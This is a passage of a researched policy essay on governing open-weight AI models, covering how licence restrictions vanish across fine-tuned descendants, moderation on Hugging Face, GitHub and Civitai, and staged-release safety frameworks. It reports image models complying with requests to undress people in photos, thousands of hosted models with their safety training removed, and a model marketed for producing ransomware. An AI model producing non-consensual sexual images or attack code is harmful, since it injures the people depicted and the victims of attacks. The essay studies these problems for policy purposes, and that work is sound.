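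A second program searched the licence texts for bans on harmful uses. It looked for words such as "surveillance" or "malware" near prohibiting words, so a text that only mentioned a danger would not count. On 200 licences that a person and an AI model had labelled, the program found 91% of those with ethical restrictions, and 96% of the licences it flagged did have them. The researchers identified 1,916 original models with such restrictions and traced 133,812 models derived from them, up to ten steps away.

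The share of descendant models still publicly showing a restriction halved every 1.31 generations. At that rate, a share starting at 100% falls to about 59% after one generation, 35% after two and 20% after three. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen families all showed substantial losses. The notices disappear because licence terms appear on a fine-tuned model's page only if the uploader puts them there, whereas the model automatically keeps most of the original's abilities.

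The researchers also asked how often an outsider could work out from public records whether a restriction applied. They counted a model as undecidable if its own licence information was missing, or if unresolved gaps or conflicts among its ancestors made its status ambiguous. If M(h) and A(h) are the shares of missing and ambiguous cases h steps from the original, the auditable share is

D(h) = 1 − (M(h) + A(h)).

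The "governance horizon" is the first step at which the auditable share, D(h), falls to 20% or less. The reported horizon of seven steps makes the problem sound more distant than it is. The auditable share was only 38% after one step, rose above half at some points between the second and fourth, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. With a cut-off of 40%, the horizon would be one step.

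Merging the weights of several models may add to the loss of use restrictions. Makers gave permissive licences to 6.6% of merged models that had both restricted and unrestricted parents, and to 4.5% of those whose parents with known terms were all restricted. The difference is small, and the age of the repositories could explain part of it.

For comparison, Xu and colleagues traced licences through PyPI, the main public library of Python software. They started with packages under the GPL, which requires anyone distributing a derivative program to keep the same terms, and scored the packages that depended on them from 1 for strict terms to 0 for permissive ones. The average fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between about 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. Xu and colleagues conclude that the collapse comes from the way people reuse models, not from openness as such,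 because software packages declare their dependencies in machine-readable form. The later levelling-off supports this conclusion, but software lost nearly half its strictness at the first step, much like models. The measures also differ, since the software measure scores how strict a licence is and the model measure records whether a particular kind of ban is still visible.

The study is also limited to one website at one moment, and it leaves out repositories with restricted access, so gated releases such as Apertus may do better. It defines "undecidable" broadly, so a model with a clear licence of its own still counts as undecidable if one ancestor's terms are missing. Most importantly, the researchers measured only labels. A restriction may still bind someone after its label has disappeared, and a missing label does not mean that anyone has used the model in a forbidden way.

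Finally, they simulated three rules that a hosting platform might adopt. Two copied restrictions from parent to child, and neither moved the horizon noticeably until the platform applied it to more than half of the unlabelled models, many of which had no labelled ancestor to copy from. The third required every model to have a declared licence and treated it as restricted if nothing was known about its ancestors. Applied to three-quarters of the unlabelled models, this rule pushed the horizon to almost 20 steps on average. But the effect came partly from assuming that models with unknown ancestors were restricted, and the rule would label some models as restricted whose developers had never meant to restrict them.

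Restrictions are even less visible in finished applications. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a training dataset through a model to an application on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Among chains with a known licence at every stage, licences written for AI models, including OpenRAIL and Llama's, were preserved in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application, while permissive licences were preserved throughout 95.1% of whole chains. Of the 321 applications with a known licence that used StarCoder, a model that writes code, 314 had dropped the model's licence terms.

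These figures probably overstate how often people break the rules. An application's licence may cover only the programmer's own code, and a program that fetches StarCoder when it runs does not necessarily relicense the model. But a company that reads only the licence of one of these applications will not learn that the model's own licence bans some uses.

### Combining model cards, use policies and licences

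In a 2026 position paper, Chae and colleagues argue that developers expect too much of any single document. A model card, which describes the model, can warn users but cannot oblige them to do anything. An acceptable-use policy sets out what users should not do, but may have no legal force. A licence has legal force, but the common ones contain no rules about use. Chae and colleagues propose that developers publish all three and make them consistent.

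They support this with a survey of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card and 85% had an explicit licence, but only 21.2% had a card or licence that mentioned an acceptable-use policy. Permissive licences covered 61.4%. More popular models were no better documented than others. 75.2% of the models had safety-specific fields. The survey also ranks safety topics by searching for keywords, but those rankings are unreliable because the keywords for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers include any form of "capability", a word developers often use to praise a model.

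The proposed safety card would record which earlier models shaped the new one, how its developer trained it to refuse harmful requests, and how it behaved when testers tried to misuse it. Anyone who modified the model would have to test it again and update the card. Chae and colleagues adopt Meta's rules for Llama 4 as the policy. Their licence is Apache 2.0, rewritten to refer to models and their outputs, with the policy attached. The developer could terminate the licence of anyone in material breach, who would then have to stop using and distributing the model.

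The redraft closes the gap in Apertus's arrangement, because anyone who redistributed the model would have to include a licence with the policy attached. However, a licence that bans certain uses is not open source by the Open Source Initiative's standard. In the European Union, a developer might also lose the AI Act's exemption from some documentation duties, which applies only to models that are under free and open-source licences and do not pose systemic risk. Attaching the policy also does not ensure that anyone reads it, or stop an uploader from leaving out the whole licence.

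Chae and colleagues accept that developers will struggle to detect breaches and to sue across borders. They would also rely on warnings that users must acknowledge before downloading, reports from other users, better visibility for well-documented models, and removal by platforms. As they note, it is an open question whether these measures would reduce misuse. They suggest comparing misuse rates between well and poorly governed models over time.

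### What a licence can do without monitoring

Developers of open models cannot see how people use their models, and even companies with hosted services have disclosed little about enforcement. In 2023, only three of ten leading developers explained how they enforced their use policies, and only two gave users any reason when enforcing them, according to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). A licence is therefore unlikely to stop a determined criminal, since someone planning fraud already risks prison and losing a software licence adds almost nothing to that risk.

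A licence can still tell well-meaning users what the developer considers unacceptable. A school or small company with no policy of its own may adopt the one that comes with the model. This works only if the terms reach them, so the loss of labels matters even when nobody intends to break the rules.

Licences have more force against established companies, which have names, assets and lawyers who check terms before a product is launched. Moonshot AI's paragraph for Kimi K2 applies only to large products, which are easy to find. Software cases show that companies face a real risk if they breach a licence. Jewitt and colleagues cite a court in Milan that held that a company had lost its right to distribute a program commercially because it failed to follow a simple open-source licence. A developer of weights would have a harder case if copyright did not apply, but a record of a company's employee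 clicking to accept the terms would help.

Companies can also avoid a licence by choosing another model. When Terraform, a program for managing cloud servers, adopted more restrictive terms, more than 140 companies moved to a free alternative version within six weeks. A firm that dislikes Meta's list of banned uses can build on Gemma 4 instead. Restrictions on lawful but contested uses are therefore likely to hold only while the restricted model is clearly better than the permissive ones, or while most developers impose similar terms.

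Finally, a breach of the licence gives a hosting platform a reason it can cite for removing a model. In 2022 and 2023, Hugging Face took down two models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, one of them called "XiJinPing Singing". *Moderating Model Marketplaces* reports that its staff publicly explained a takedown by citing a section of the underlying project's licence, so the platform did not need a court ruling or a new law. The case also shows that a licence can provide a neutral-sounding reason for a politically sensitive removal. Hugging Face at first redacted the record of the takedown request, then partly restored it and said that the request came from the rights holder. A platform can rely on a licence in this way only if it knows which terms apply to a model, and for most descendants of restricted models, the public record no longer shows those terms after a single modification.

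## The case for moderation by the platforms that host models

A hosting platform sets its own rules for uploads, so it can act against a model without relying on the developer's licence, even long after the developer has lost control of the model. If someone retrains an open model to produce pictures of a real person, the original developer can do little, but the site hosting the new version can take it down the same day. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Robert Gorwa of the WZB Berlin Social Science Center and Michael Veale of University College London call Hugging Face a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy because companies, universities and hobbyists all publish there.

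### What hosts can borrow from social media

After years of judging what users upload, the larger social networks have settled on similar practices. They publish rules so that users know in advance what the company will remove. They also accept complaints from people harmed by a post, a practice known as notice and takedown, which has a basis in law. Under a 1998 American copyright statute, a rights holder can notify a platform of an infringing upload, and the uploader can respond with a counter-notice. In the European Union, a platform can become liable for illegal material if it knows about it and fails to remove it quickly. The complaint must be precise enough for a "diligent economic operator" to recognise the problem without a detailed legal or factual investigation.

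Penalties range from putting a warning in front of a post, to showing it to fewer people, to deleting it, to closing the user's account. Users can usually appeal, and some companies publish figures on the results. For example, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers how much hateful material the company acted on, how much of it staff or software found before anyone complained, and how much the company restored after an appeal or after discovering a mistake.

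All of this assumes that a moderator can tell whether an upload breaks a rule by looking at it. This is often difficult with posts, and Gorwa and Veale argue it is much harder with models.

### Models as content and as tools

A model can contain content that people can extract. GPT-J, an open language model from 2021, memorised at least 1% of its training data. If a simple request makes a model reproduce a copyrighted text or an illegal picture, Gorwa and Veale see little difference between hosting the model and hosting a compressed copy of that text or picture. British law on child abuse images already covers data that someone can convert into a realistic indecent picture, and Gorwa and Veale think some image generators would meet that definition.

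Models also combine what they have learned. A model may imitate a singer's voice in a song the singer never recorded, or assemble a person's biography from scattered posts that nobody had connected. A host could not find such material by searching the training data, even if the developer supplied all of it, because it does not exist until the model generates it.

Gorwa and Veale describe three ways a host can judge a model as a tool. It can consider what the uploader intended, which it can often infer from the model's name and description. It can wait for evidence that people have misused the model. Or it can assess what the model could do and how much damage might follow. Gorwa and Veale compare these approaches to legal standards based on intent, knowledge and strict liability, which applies regardless of what a person meant or knew.

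Judging intent takes by far the least work, since a moderator only has to read a web page, but the uploader writes that page. An image editor whose description mentions only backgrounds and lighting would pass, even if it will also undress anyone in a photograph. To catch it, the host would have to test the model or learn of its misuse from someone else, and much of that misuse happens on computers the host can't see. Some social media practices therefore carry over to models better than others.

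| Practice | On a social network | On a site that hosts models |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Describe words and pictures that a moderator can see | Work for a model's stated purpose, less well for abilities that only testing reveals |
| Notice and takedown | The moderator can usually check a complaint by looking at the post | Works for a copied file or a model named after a real person; other complaints may need technical tests |
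| Graded penalties | Lower ranking means fewer people see the post | Lower ranking means fewer people find the model, but one download allows unlimited use |
| Appeals | The user argues about the meaning of a post | The uploader argues about likely uses, which neither side can fully know |
| Transparency reports | Show how much the platform removed and restored | Can show the same, but not what people did with copies they had already downloaded |

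### Cases from three platforms

Hugging Face had no detailed content policy when it faced its first big controversy in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher, had trained GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a message board known for far-right hate. He let the model, GPT-4chan, post more than 30,000 messages on the same board, then uploaded it to Hugging Face for anyone to try or download.

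Three days later Clem Delangue, the chief executive, criticised the experiment but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let people use it without technical skill. The staff eventually blocked access, explaining that they could find no licence or gate that would limit the model to research. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and a model like this could indeed help researchers build hate speech detectors. The company left the page and its discussion online, so outsiders could at least follow the reasoning.

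GitHub has faced similar questions about software for longer. In 2020 the American recording industry asked it to remove a program that downloads videos from YouTube, claiming that it bypassed copyright protection. GitHub complied, then restored the program after a public outcry and, apparently, legal advice that the program used only ordinary web technology. The company set up a $1 million fund to help developers contest such requests, and by September 2023 it had offered legal help in more than forty cases. A host without the money or expertise to examine the claim might have left the program offline.

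In 2021 GitHub removed code that demonstrated an attack on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email system. The removal angered many security researchers, partly because they routinely publish such demonstrations once a fix is available and partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub then drafted a rule against malicious software that supports ongoing attacks. After consulting users, it narrowed the rule to cases where attackers use GitHub's own servers to deliver the software. This let researchers keep publishing and studying the code while allowing GitHub to disrupt attacks in progress.

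GitHub's treatment of fake imagery depended more on apparent purpose. It kept a popular face-swapping program, which people could use for satire as well as abuse, but for a time required visitors to log in before downloading it. It removed copies of an app that made fake nude pictures of women, although Gorwa and Veale found several copies still on the site in late 2023.

Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, started in late 2022 with almost no moderation. Its staff said they had copied their terms of service from a standard text and that "none of us are lawyers". The site grew quickly, to an estimated 25 to 30 million visits a month in 2023, reportedly with fewer than ten employees. When an artist complained about a model that imitated their style, Civitai held a contest for the best imitation.

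In mid-2023 the company banned sexual images of real people and began scanning images with software. It sent pictures from some models to a human reviewer, but apparently only when the uploader had labelled the model as representing a real person or a minor. People making abusive models therefore had a reason to leave the label off. The site also let users offer rewards for models of particular people, which encouraged people to make material that the company then had to police. The three companies had different attitudes to moderation, but each wrote much of its policy only after a scandal or complaint.

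### Hugging Face's current policy

Hugging Face rewrote its rules in June 2023 and has revised them since. The version in force in autumn 2026 is dated 10 April 2025, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an entry in ConductAtlas' independent archive of platforms' terms. The archive had recorded no later changes to the policy by 21 October 2026.

According to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, the content the policy restricts includes hate speech, harassment, terrorist material, any sexual content involving minors, and sexual content used to harass people or made without their explicit consent. The policy also restricts publishing private information, infringing intellectual property, and content designed to disrupt computer systems or gain unauthorised access to them. Before uploading a model, users are required to take steps to minimise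 the risk that someone could use it to generate child abuse or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas lists that duty under Australian users, so it may not apply everywhere.

Most of these categories depend on purpose or consent, with words such as "designed" and "used for". The duty to minimise risk before uploading depends instead on what a model could do. Hugging Face asks uploaders to assess this so that it does not have to test millions of models itself, but uploaders may have no means of testing them either.

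After listing the categories of content it moderates, Hugging Face adds that "we may also moderate other types of Content in response to evolving challenges" from advances in machine learning, according to ConductAtlas' *Broad Discretionary Moderation for Evolving ML Content*. The company says it will treat consent as a core value when it does so.

GPT-4chan, which appeared before any rule covered it, illustrates the case for a clause that lets a host restrict models its rules don't yet address. Without the clause, the host would have to leave a new kind of harmful model up until it had written a rule, while people kept downloading it. The drawback is that uploaders can't know in advance what the host will decide to restrict. ConductAtlas notes that the scope of this power is undefined.

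Consent helps with some decisions. If a model imitates a living person, the company can ask whether that person agreed. But consent is little help with a model that writes malicious code, because the eventual victims are unknown and can't be asked. The clause is therefore vaguest about the dangers that new capabilities are most likely to bring. It may also add less power than it appears to, because a ban on content that "harms individuals or groups" could already cover a great deal. Whether officials and companies should have this kind of discretion at all is a broader question.

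### Labels, ranking, gates and removal

Hugging Face has several options besides deleting a model. ConductAtlas lists asking the uploader to change the content, taking it out of the rankings, adding a "Not for All Audiences" tag, restricting interactions, removing the content or disabling access to it, and suspending the account. Hugging Face's 2023 *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes two other options. The company could ask the uploader to put the model behind a gate or make it private.

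The tag is the mildest of these measures. Visitors to a tagged page see a notice, which they can click through or turn off in their settings. Like a warning on a social network, it protects people from violent or sexual material they did not want to see. It does not protect a woman whose face someone is putting on pornographic images, because that person will click through the notice.

Ranking a model lower hides it from people who are browsing, but anyone with a direct link can still reach it. A gate requires people to give contact details before they download a model, but Gorwa and Veale suggest that it could amount to "friction theatre", since hosts do not verify those details. Hugging Face used a stricter gate for Llama 2, admitting only people whose email addresses were on a list that Meta supplied, though few uploaders have the staff to check applicants as Meta did. Making a model private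 or disabling it stops only new downloads from that page.

These measures work better against casual misuse than against determined users. Someone who wants to embarrass a classmate may give up if the easy online version disappears, but a criminal group with its own computers only needs to get the file once. Graded measures are still worth having because they give a host options between full promotion and deletion when a model has both good and bad uses.

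Most cases begin with a report. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that a user picks a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and describes the problem, and the site then opens a public discussion on the model's page. The uploader can reply, and others can see how the dispute ends. This process suits an argument about a biased dataset but not the victim of a sexual deepfake, because a public complaint may draw attention to the model and the victim. The company also accepts reports by email, which is better in such cases.

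Uploaders can also contest moderation decisions. If Hugging Face removes a model over copyright, the uploader can send a counter-notice, and the complainant then has 14 US business days to take legal action. For other decisions, users can complain to the company or go to a certified body that settles disputes outside court. On paper, Hugging Face has most of the moderation procedures that a large social network offers.

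### How enforcement has worked

The fullest test of enforcement so far concerns sexual images of real people. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) reported three studies by the European nonprofit AI Forensics on Hugging Face's Spaces, which are small web apps that let visitors use a model in the browser.

On 25 June 2026, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories of generative AI, up to 100 in each. An AI model then read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these contained code to check their output, and none checked the text or pictures that users put in. These figures count only safeguards that a Space's creator had written into the code. A model might still refuse harmful requests because of its training.

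The researchers tested the nine models that powered the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces by asking each, once and in plain words, to undress the person in a picture. They used an AI-generated picture to avoid harming anyone. Seven of the nine models complied. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, notes that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests. Nine models are a small sample, but visitors to that category were most likely to encounter these nine.

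For the third part, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded what people asked for and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week the Spaces collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. An AI model sorted them, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. The model classed 73% as sexual. Of these, 83% (about 650) were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of the people targeted were women. About 50 of the sexual requests, or 6.7%, targeted a minor.

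It is doubtful that 73% is a lower bound. Bouchaud and Semenzin regard it as one because they had not advertised the Spaces for sexual use, but a person who got an error message may have reworded the request and tried again, and each new wording would count. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or addresses, so they can't say how many people made the requests or how many of the pictures showed real people. The experiment shows that people bring such requests to an ordinary-looking image editor within days, but it doesn't establish what share of all image editing on Hugging Face is abusive.

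These findings are awkward for Hugging Face because Spaces should be the easiest part of its platform to moderate. A Space runs on the company's own servers, much like a closed service, so the company could in principle require filters there or apply its own. It would still have to distinguish abuse from lawful adult material. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) argues that flagging explicit output is not enough, since people can make such images consensually. A detector also has to check whether the person in the original picture is recognisable in the result.

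AI Forensics built a prototype that tests apps for this ability and used it to automatically identify capable apps on Hugging Face Spaces, according to an August update to its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). Such a test can't establish whether the person pictured agreed, because someone may upload a picture of themselves. But it would let a host require safeguards from a short list of capable apps instead of inspecting more than a million. A European Union ban on AI systems that make such images without reasonable safeguards began to apply in December 2026, which gives hosts another reason to try such testing.

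Hugging Face had known of the general problem for at least a year. When journalists asked in July 2025 about models for making pornographic deepfakes of celebrities, some of them teenagers, a spokesperson said the company was always working to identify content that broke its rules and invited them to report examples. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* adds that the spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the company searched for such models itself. Relying on reports is reasonable for copyright, where owners have a reason to look for violations, but the target of a deepfake model may never learn that it exists.

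Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed for breaking into computers, but a model that has lost its safeguards and no longer refuses requests is not necessarily designed for that. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that, in July 2026, the company hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safety training. One developer of software that removes safeguards told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine". Some security researchers want such a model for legitimate work, much as Hugging Face's own staff needed a model that would process attack code after the July intrusion.

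In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. In November, the same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards, behind a page of conditions. The uploader also offered other unrestricted models. Models from other uploaders remained too, including some that their makers promoted for offensive security. The makers of one claimed it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one model and left the others.

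The company may have removed the model because of its name. If so, an uploader could avoid removal by choosing a blander name, and the weights would be just as capable. The company also applied any such rule unevenly, since similarly marketed models stayed up. "Offensive security" can mean criminal hacking or authorised security testing, so the company may have had a reason for each decision. Without an explanation, neither uploaders nor critics can tell whether it did.

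An older case involved a political figure. When Hugging Face removed a singing model of Xi Jinping in 2023, one of its founders cited the company's ban on impersonation without consent and the underlying software's licence. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* found that the site still hosted essentially similar models of Joe Biden, then the American president. The consent rule would explain the difference only if Biden had consented. Another possible explanation is that a rights holder requested the removal of the Xi model, while nobody may have complained about the Biden models, but that would make a politician's protection depend on who complains.

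### Inconsistent decisions and outside pressure

Critics can fairly conclude from this record that Hugging Face applies its rules unevenly. Some unevenness is unavoidable on a site with millions of models, and social networks make contradictory decisions too. But reviewers wouldn't need to check every model, because about 45,000 repositories account for nearly all downloads. Checking those would help most with powerful general models and less with deepfakes of private individuals, since a model that only a dozen people download can still ruin someone's life.

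Gorwa and Veale doubt that hosts can do all the necessary analysis themselves. They propose standard "evidence packs", forms setting out what a complainant must show, such as a repeatable test of what a model produces or records of misuse elsewhere. These would give a small moderation team a starting point for checking claims and make similar models more likely to get the same treatment. They also think a host should enforce only licences that are on an approved list and have terms it can apply in practice. Such a list might have prevented the company from relying on a vague ban on "political activities" in the Xi case. Victims rarely have the skills to test a model for an evidence pack, however, so someone would have to fund organisations to do it for them.

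Pressure from governments is harder to deal with, because a host may act without admitting the reason. In 2021, a Beijing industry body sent GitHub a request about software that imitated Xi Jinping's voice. GitHub published the request, and many of the listed projects remained available in Europe. Hugging Face was less open about a takedown involving Xi, and Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether officials had been behind it. Another repository, named after Winnie the Pooh, a common joke about Xi, disappeared with no published request.

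Official pressure can also push a company to enforce rules it already has. Two days after the AI Forensics findings appeared, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published a senator's letter to Hugging Face. In it, the senator asks how the company reviewed image-editing Spaces before they became public. The letter concerns abuse that Hugging Face's own policy forbids, and anyone can read it and judge the demand. That is a better model for government involvement than a private request, although a public letter from a powerful politician could still frighten a company into removing lawful material.

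Companies that provide essential services to a host may have more influence over it than legislators do. Civitai kept hosting models of real people through years of bad publicity. It banned them in May 2025 under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, and deleted at least 50,000. Many people would welcome the result, but payment companies answer to neither Civitai's users nor the public, and they could use the same power against legal sexual material or unpopular politics. Gorwa and Veale noted that the EU's heaviest duties for platforms applied only to those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in 2023, and Hugging Face was probably smaller. When a host has few legal duties, its decisions depend more on pressure from others.

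### Whether removal achieves anything

Deleted models often reappear. When Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user described spending an hour downloading celebrity models before the site could delete them. Civitai later introduced Vault, a private storage feature that let users keep a resource after the site had deleted it from public view. Other systems are designed to resist moderation. Shoggoth, launched in 2023, shares models directly between users' computers, so no company can take them down. Attempts at removal can also backfire. After the artist complained to Civitai, more users began making imitations.

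The best evidence on how many models survive a ban comes from Civitai's 2025 ban. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, had listed the models that Civitai deleted, and 404 Media used their list to find more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. The ban had plainly moved part of the problem to another host, but the models found there were only about a tenth of those deleted. Others surely survived on private disks or smaller sites, where fewer people would come across them.

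Moving a model to another site can also make it harder to use. Civitai showed sample pictures and let visitors browse by type, whereas users complained in 2023 that Hugging Face gave no such overview. People who already know what to look for will manage on either site, but a teenager who has just had the idea may not manage without an overview. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, makes a similar point about models for cyberattacks. He told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering everyone a model with the safeguards already removed.

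So removal helps most where harm grows with the number of casual users, as with deepfakes and harassment, and much less where one skilled group could do enormous damage with a single copy. No one has measured how far either kind of harm falls after a takedown, and the Civitai figures count models, not victims. If hosts agreed to recognise one another's removals by comparing files, they could at least stop exact copies from moving between them. But a small change to the weights would defeat a simple comparison, and a shared list would spread any host's mistakes to all the others.

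### Ownership by a chipmaker

Nvidia agreed in 2026 to buy Hugging Face. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'* puts the price at $12.9 billion, including $1 billion in shares to retain staff, and reports that the deal needs regulators' approval. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the companies expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Hugging Face has therefore done all its enforcement so far as an independent company.

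Nvidia's interest in chip sales may make it reluctant to remove popular models. It also develops open models and could favour them in the rankings, or give less prominence to models that run best on competitors' hardware. Lower ranking is a particular concern because uploaders can see when a model has been removed but may never notice that it is being shown to fewer people. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised that Hugging Face will remain "an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem", but this is more about access for other companies than about moderation.

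GitHub's experience under Microsoft gives some idea of what to expect. Its removal of the Exchange code raised this suspicion because the code attacked a Microsoft product. But GitHub then consulted its users and adopted a narrower rule than it had first proposed. Users could push back because the removal was visible and the company discussed the policy openly. A rich owner could also pay for the testing and staff that Hugging Face seems to lack, and Nvidia has more than enough money.

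Nvidia could make its promise easier to check by having Hugging Face publish regular figures on removals, ranking changes and appeals, with separate counts for Nvidia's models and its competitors' models. If Hugging Face began publishing before the sale closed, outsiders could compare later figures with the earlier ones to judge whether Nvidia had changed how the site treats models.

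## The case for release only after safety has been shown

Hosting platforms usually act on a model after people have started downloading it, and deleting it does not remove the copies they already have. Some researchers and companies therefore want the main check to happen before publication. They think developers should have to show that releasing the weights is acceptably safe, with stronger evidence for more capable models. A small model that corrects grammar would need little beyond ordinary documentation, while a model that can break into computer systems without help would need extensive tests, and its developer might have to keep the weights on its own servers.

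The main reason to wait is that a developer can correct the mistake of waiting too long but cannot undo a release. People who like open models also have a reason to be cautious. Researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, warn in Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that a single case of misuse could end openness altogether.

### From GPT-2 to Mythos Preview

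Early developers routinely released their models' weights. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) cites AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and GPT-1, which OpenAI released in June 2018. OpenAI broke with this practice in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. It published larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, fewer than the largest Olmicro model has today. Both sides of the debate can cite this episode, since nobody can tell whether the caution prevented misuse or was unnecessary.

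OpenAI then released no open-weight language model for more than five years. In 2025 it planned a new one and promised to test it under its Preparedness Framework, an internal procedure for assessing dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It delayed the release, citing safety concerns, and published the model that August. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) suggested that the delay might set an important precedent, but pointed out that OpenAI was applying its own standard with no outside oversight.

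By 2026, developers were worried about much more than deceptive text. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic never planned to publish the weights, but developers of open models have since borrowed the idea of giving defenders access first.

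### Why the threshold is lower for open weights

The most detailed version of this approach for open models is the framework that Tse and colleagues published in 2026 for Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, and the developer Z.AI. It covers only models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of the strongest models available. A developer considers four things together to decide how much risk is too much.

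A model's deployment environment is where people run it and who supervises them. The provider of a closed model can impose the same rules on every customer, but people who download weights may put them into a medical product, a bank's software or a private project, under different laws and without supervision.

Another factor is the threat source, meaning who or what could cause harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on tricks that others have published, from skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional engineering teams, and groups with resources comparable to the original developer's. A closed service can try to keep some of these people out, whereas an open release is available to all of them. Once a professional team has removed an open model's safeguards and uploaded the result, an ordinary user only has to download it.

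An enabling capability is something a model can do that makes a particular harm possible. Testers can assess a closed model for these capabilities as customers receive it, with its refusals and monitoring in place, but they have to assess an open model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do after further training.

The last consideration is societal resilience, or how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. It improves when companies secure their networks, when suppliers of synthetic DNA check what customers are ordering, and when people learn to recognise manipulation. Open release can also improve resilience by giving defenders a model they can run and adapt.

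A release crosses the threshold when the environment, the threats and the model's capability together exceed what society can absorb. The same model may therefore be acceptable behind an API but unacceptable as a download. Suppose a model can plan an attack on a company's network. A provider can train it to refuse, watch for customers who try to get around the refusals, and close their accounts. If the provider publishes the weights, it can no longer monitor users or close their accounts, and the refusals may not last. More people can then use the model's full ability, even though that ability has not changed, so developers of open models have to stop and take precautions at a lower level of measured ability.

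Tse and colleagues concede that the contrast is less sharp in practice, because customers can sometimes override a closed model's safeguards when the provider lets them train it further. A larger weakness is that they recommend a "holistic judgment" of the four considerations and give no numbers for combining them, so two careful reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. But a number would be hard to defend when resilience varies so much between countries, and the approach at least allows the threshold to rise as defences improve.

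### What a developer may do above the threshold

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A model is in the green zone if its remaining risk is broadly acceptable, including the risk from versions that others have deliberately retrained for harm. Its developer can publish the weights with documentation and ways for people to report problems. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures. The developer can then release the model in stages, restrict it to vetted researchers or particular uses, or offer it through an API while deciding whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends or postpones the release. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, people can only strengthen defences against it.

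The yellow zone is the difficult one for open models because the usual safeguards depend on controlling access. Developers of closed models usually handle such risks by checking customers' identities, filtering requests and monitoring use, but a developer cannot rely on these measures to justify publishing a yellow-zone model's weights. Before release, the developer has to find evidence that the model is safer than it seemed, make a lasting change to the model, or wait for society to become better prepared.

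Özcan and colleagues propose similar tiers in *Beyond the Binary*. They expect open release to remain suitable for most models. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, they would allow downloads only by researchers with verified credentials, as UK Biobank does with health data. Other researchers could work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them its weights. They accept that most of the world might never have access to some future models, which may be too dangerous for any open tier.

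The Biobank comparison is useful but only partly reassuring. Institutions can discipline their researchers who handle health data, and they could do the same with verified researchers who have access to a powerful model. But one leaked copy of the weights would turn restricted access into open release. A sandbox avoids this problem but limits what researchers can do.

The two proposals differ most over who should judge. Tse and colleagues leave the classification largely to developers, with outside audits for the strongest models. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to lead in setting thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biology. They recommend the "safety case", a structured argument, used by Britain's AI Security Institute, that sets out specific claims about a system's safety and the evidence for each. This would let outsiders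 dispute a particular claim instead of a developer's overall impression, but it would not guarantee agreement. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, from the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND. Both found that current systems still required substantial expertise, but they conveyed very different levels of urgency.

A third version comes from Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that published Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* on 31 July 2026 after releasing two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It asks whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. A developer would start with access for a small group through an API, then widen it in steps:

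- Selected defenders use the model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can.
- Vetted defenders train it further to build tools that detect or block attacks.
- Vetted safety researchers examine its internal states.
- The public uses it under monitoring, which shows what kinds of misuse people attempt.

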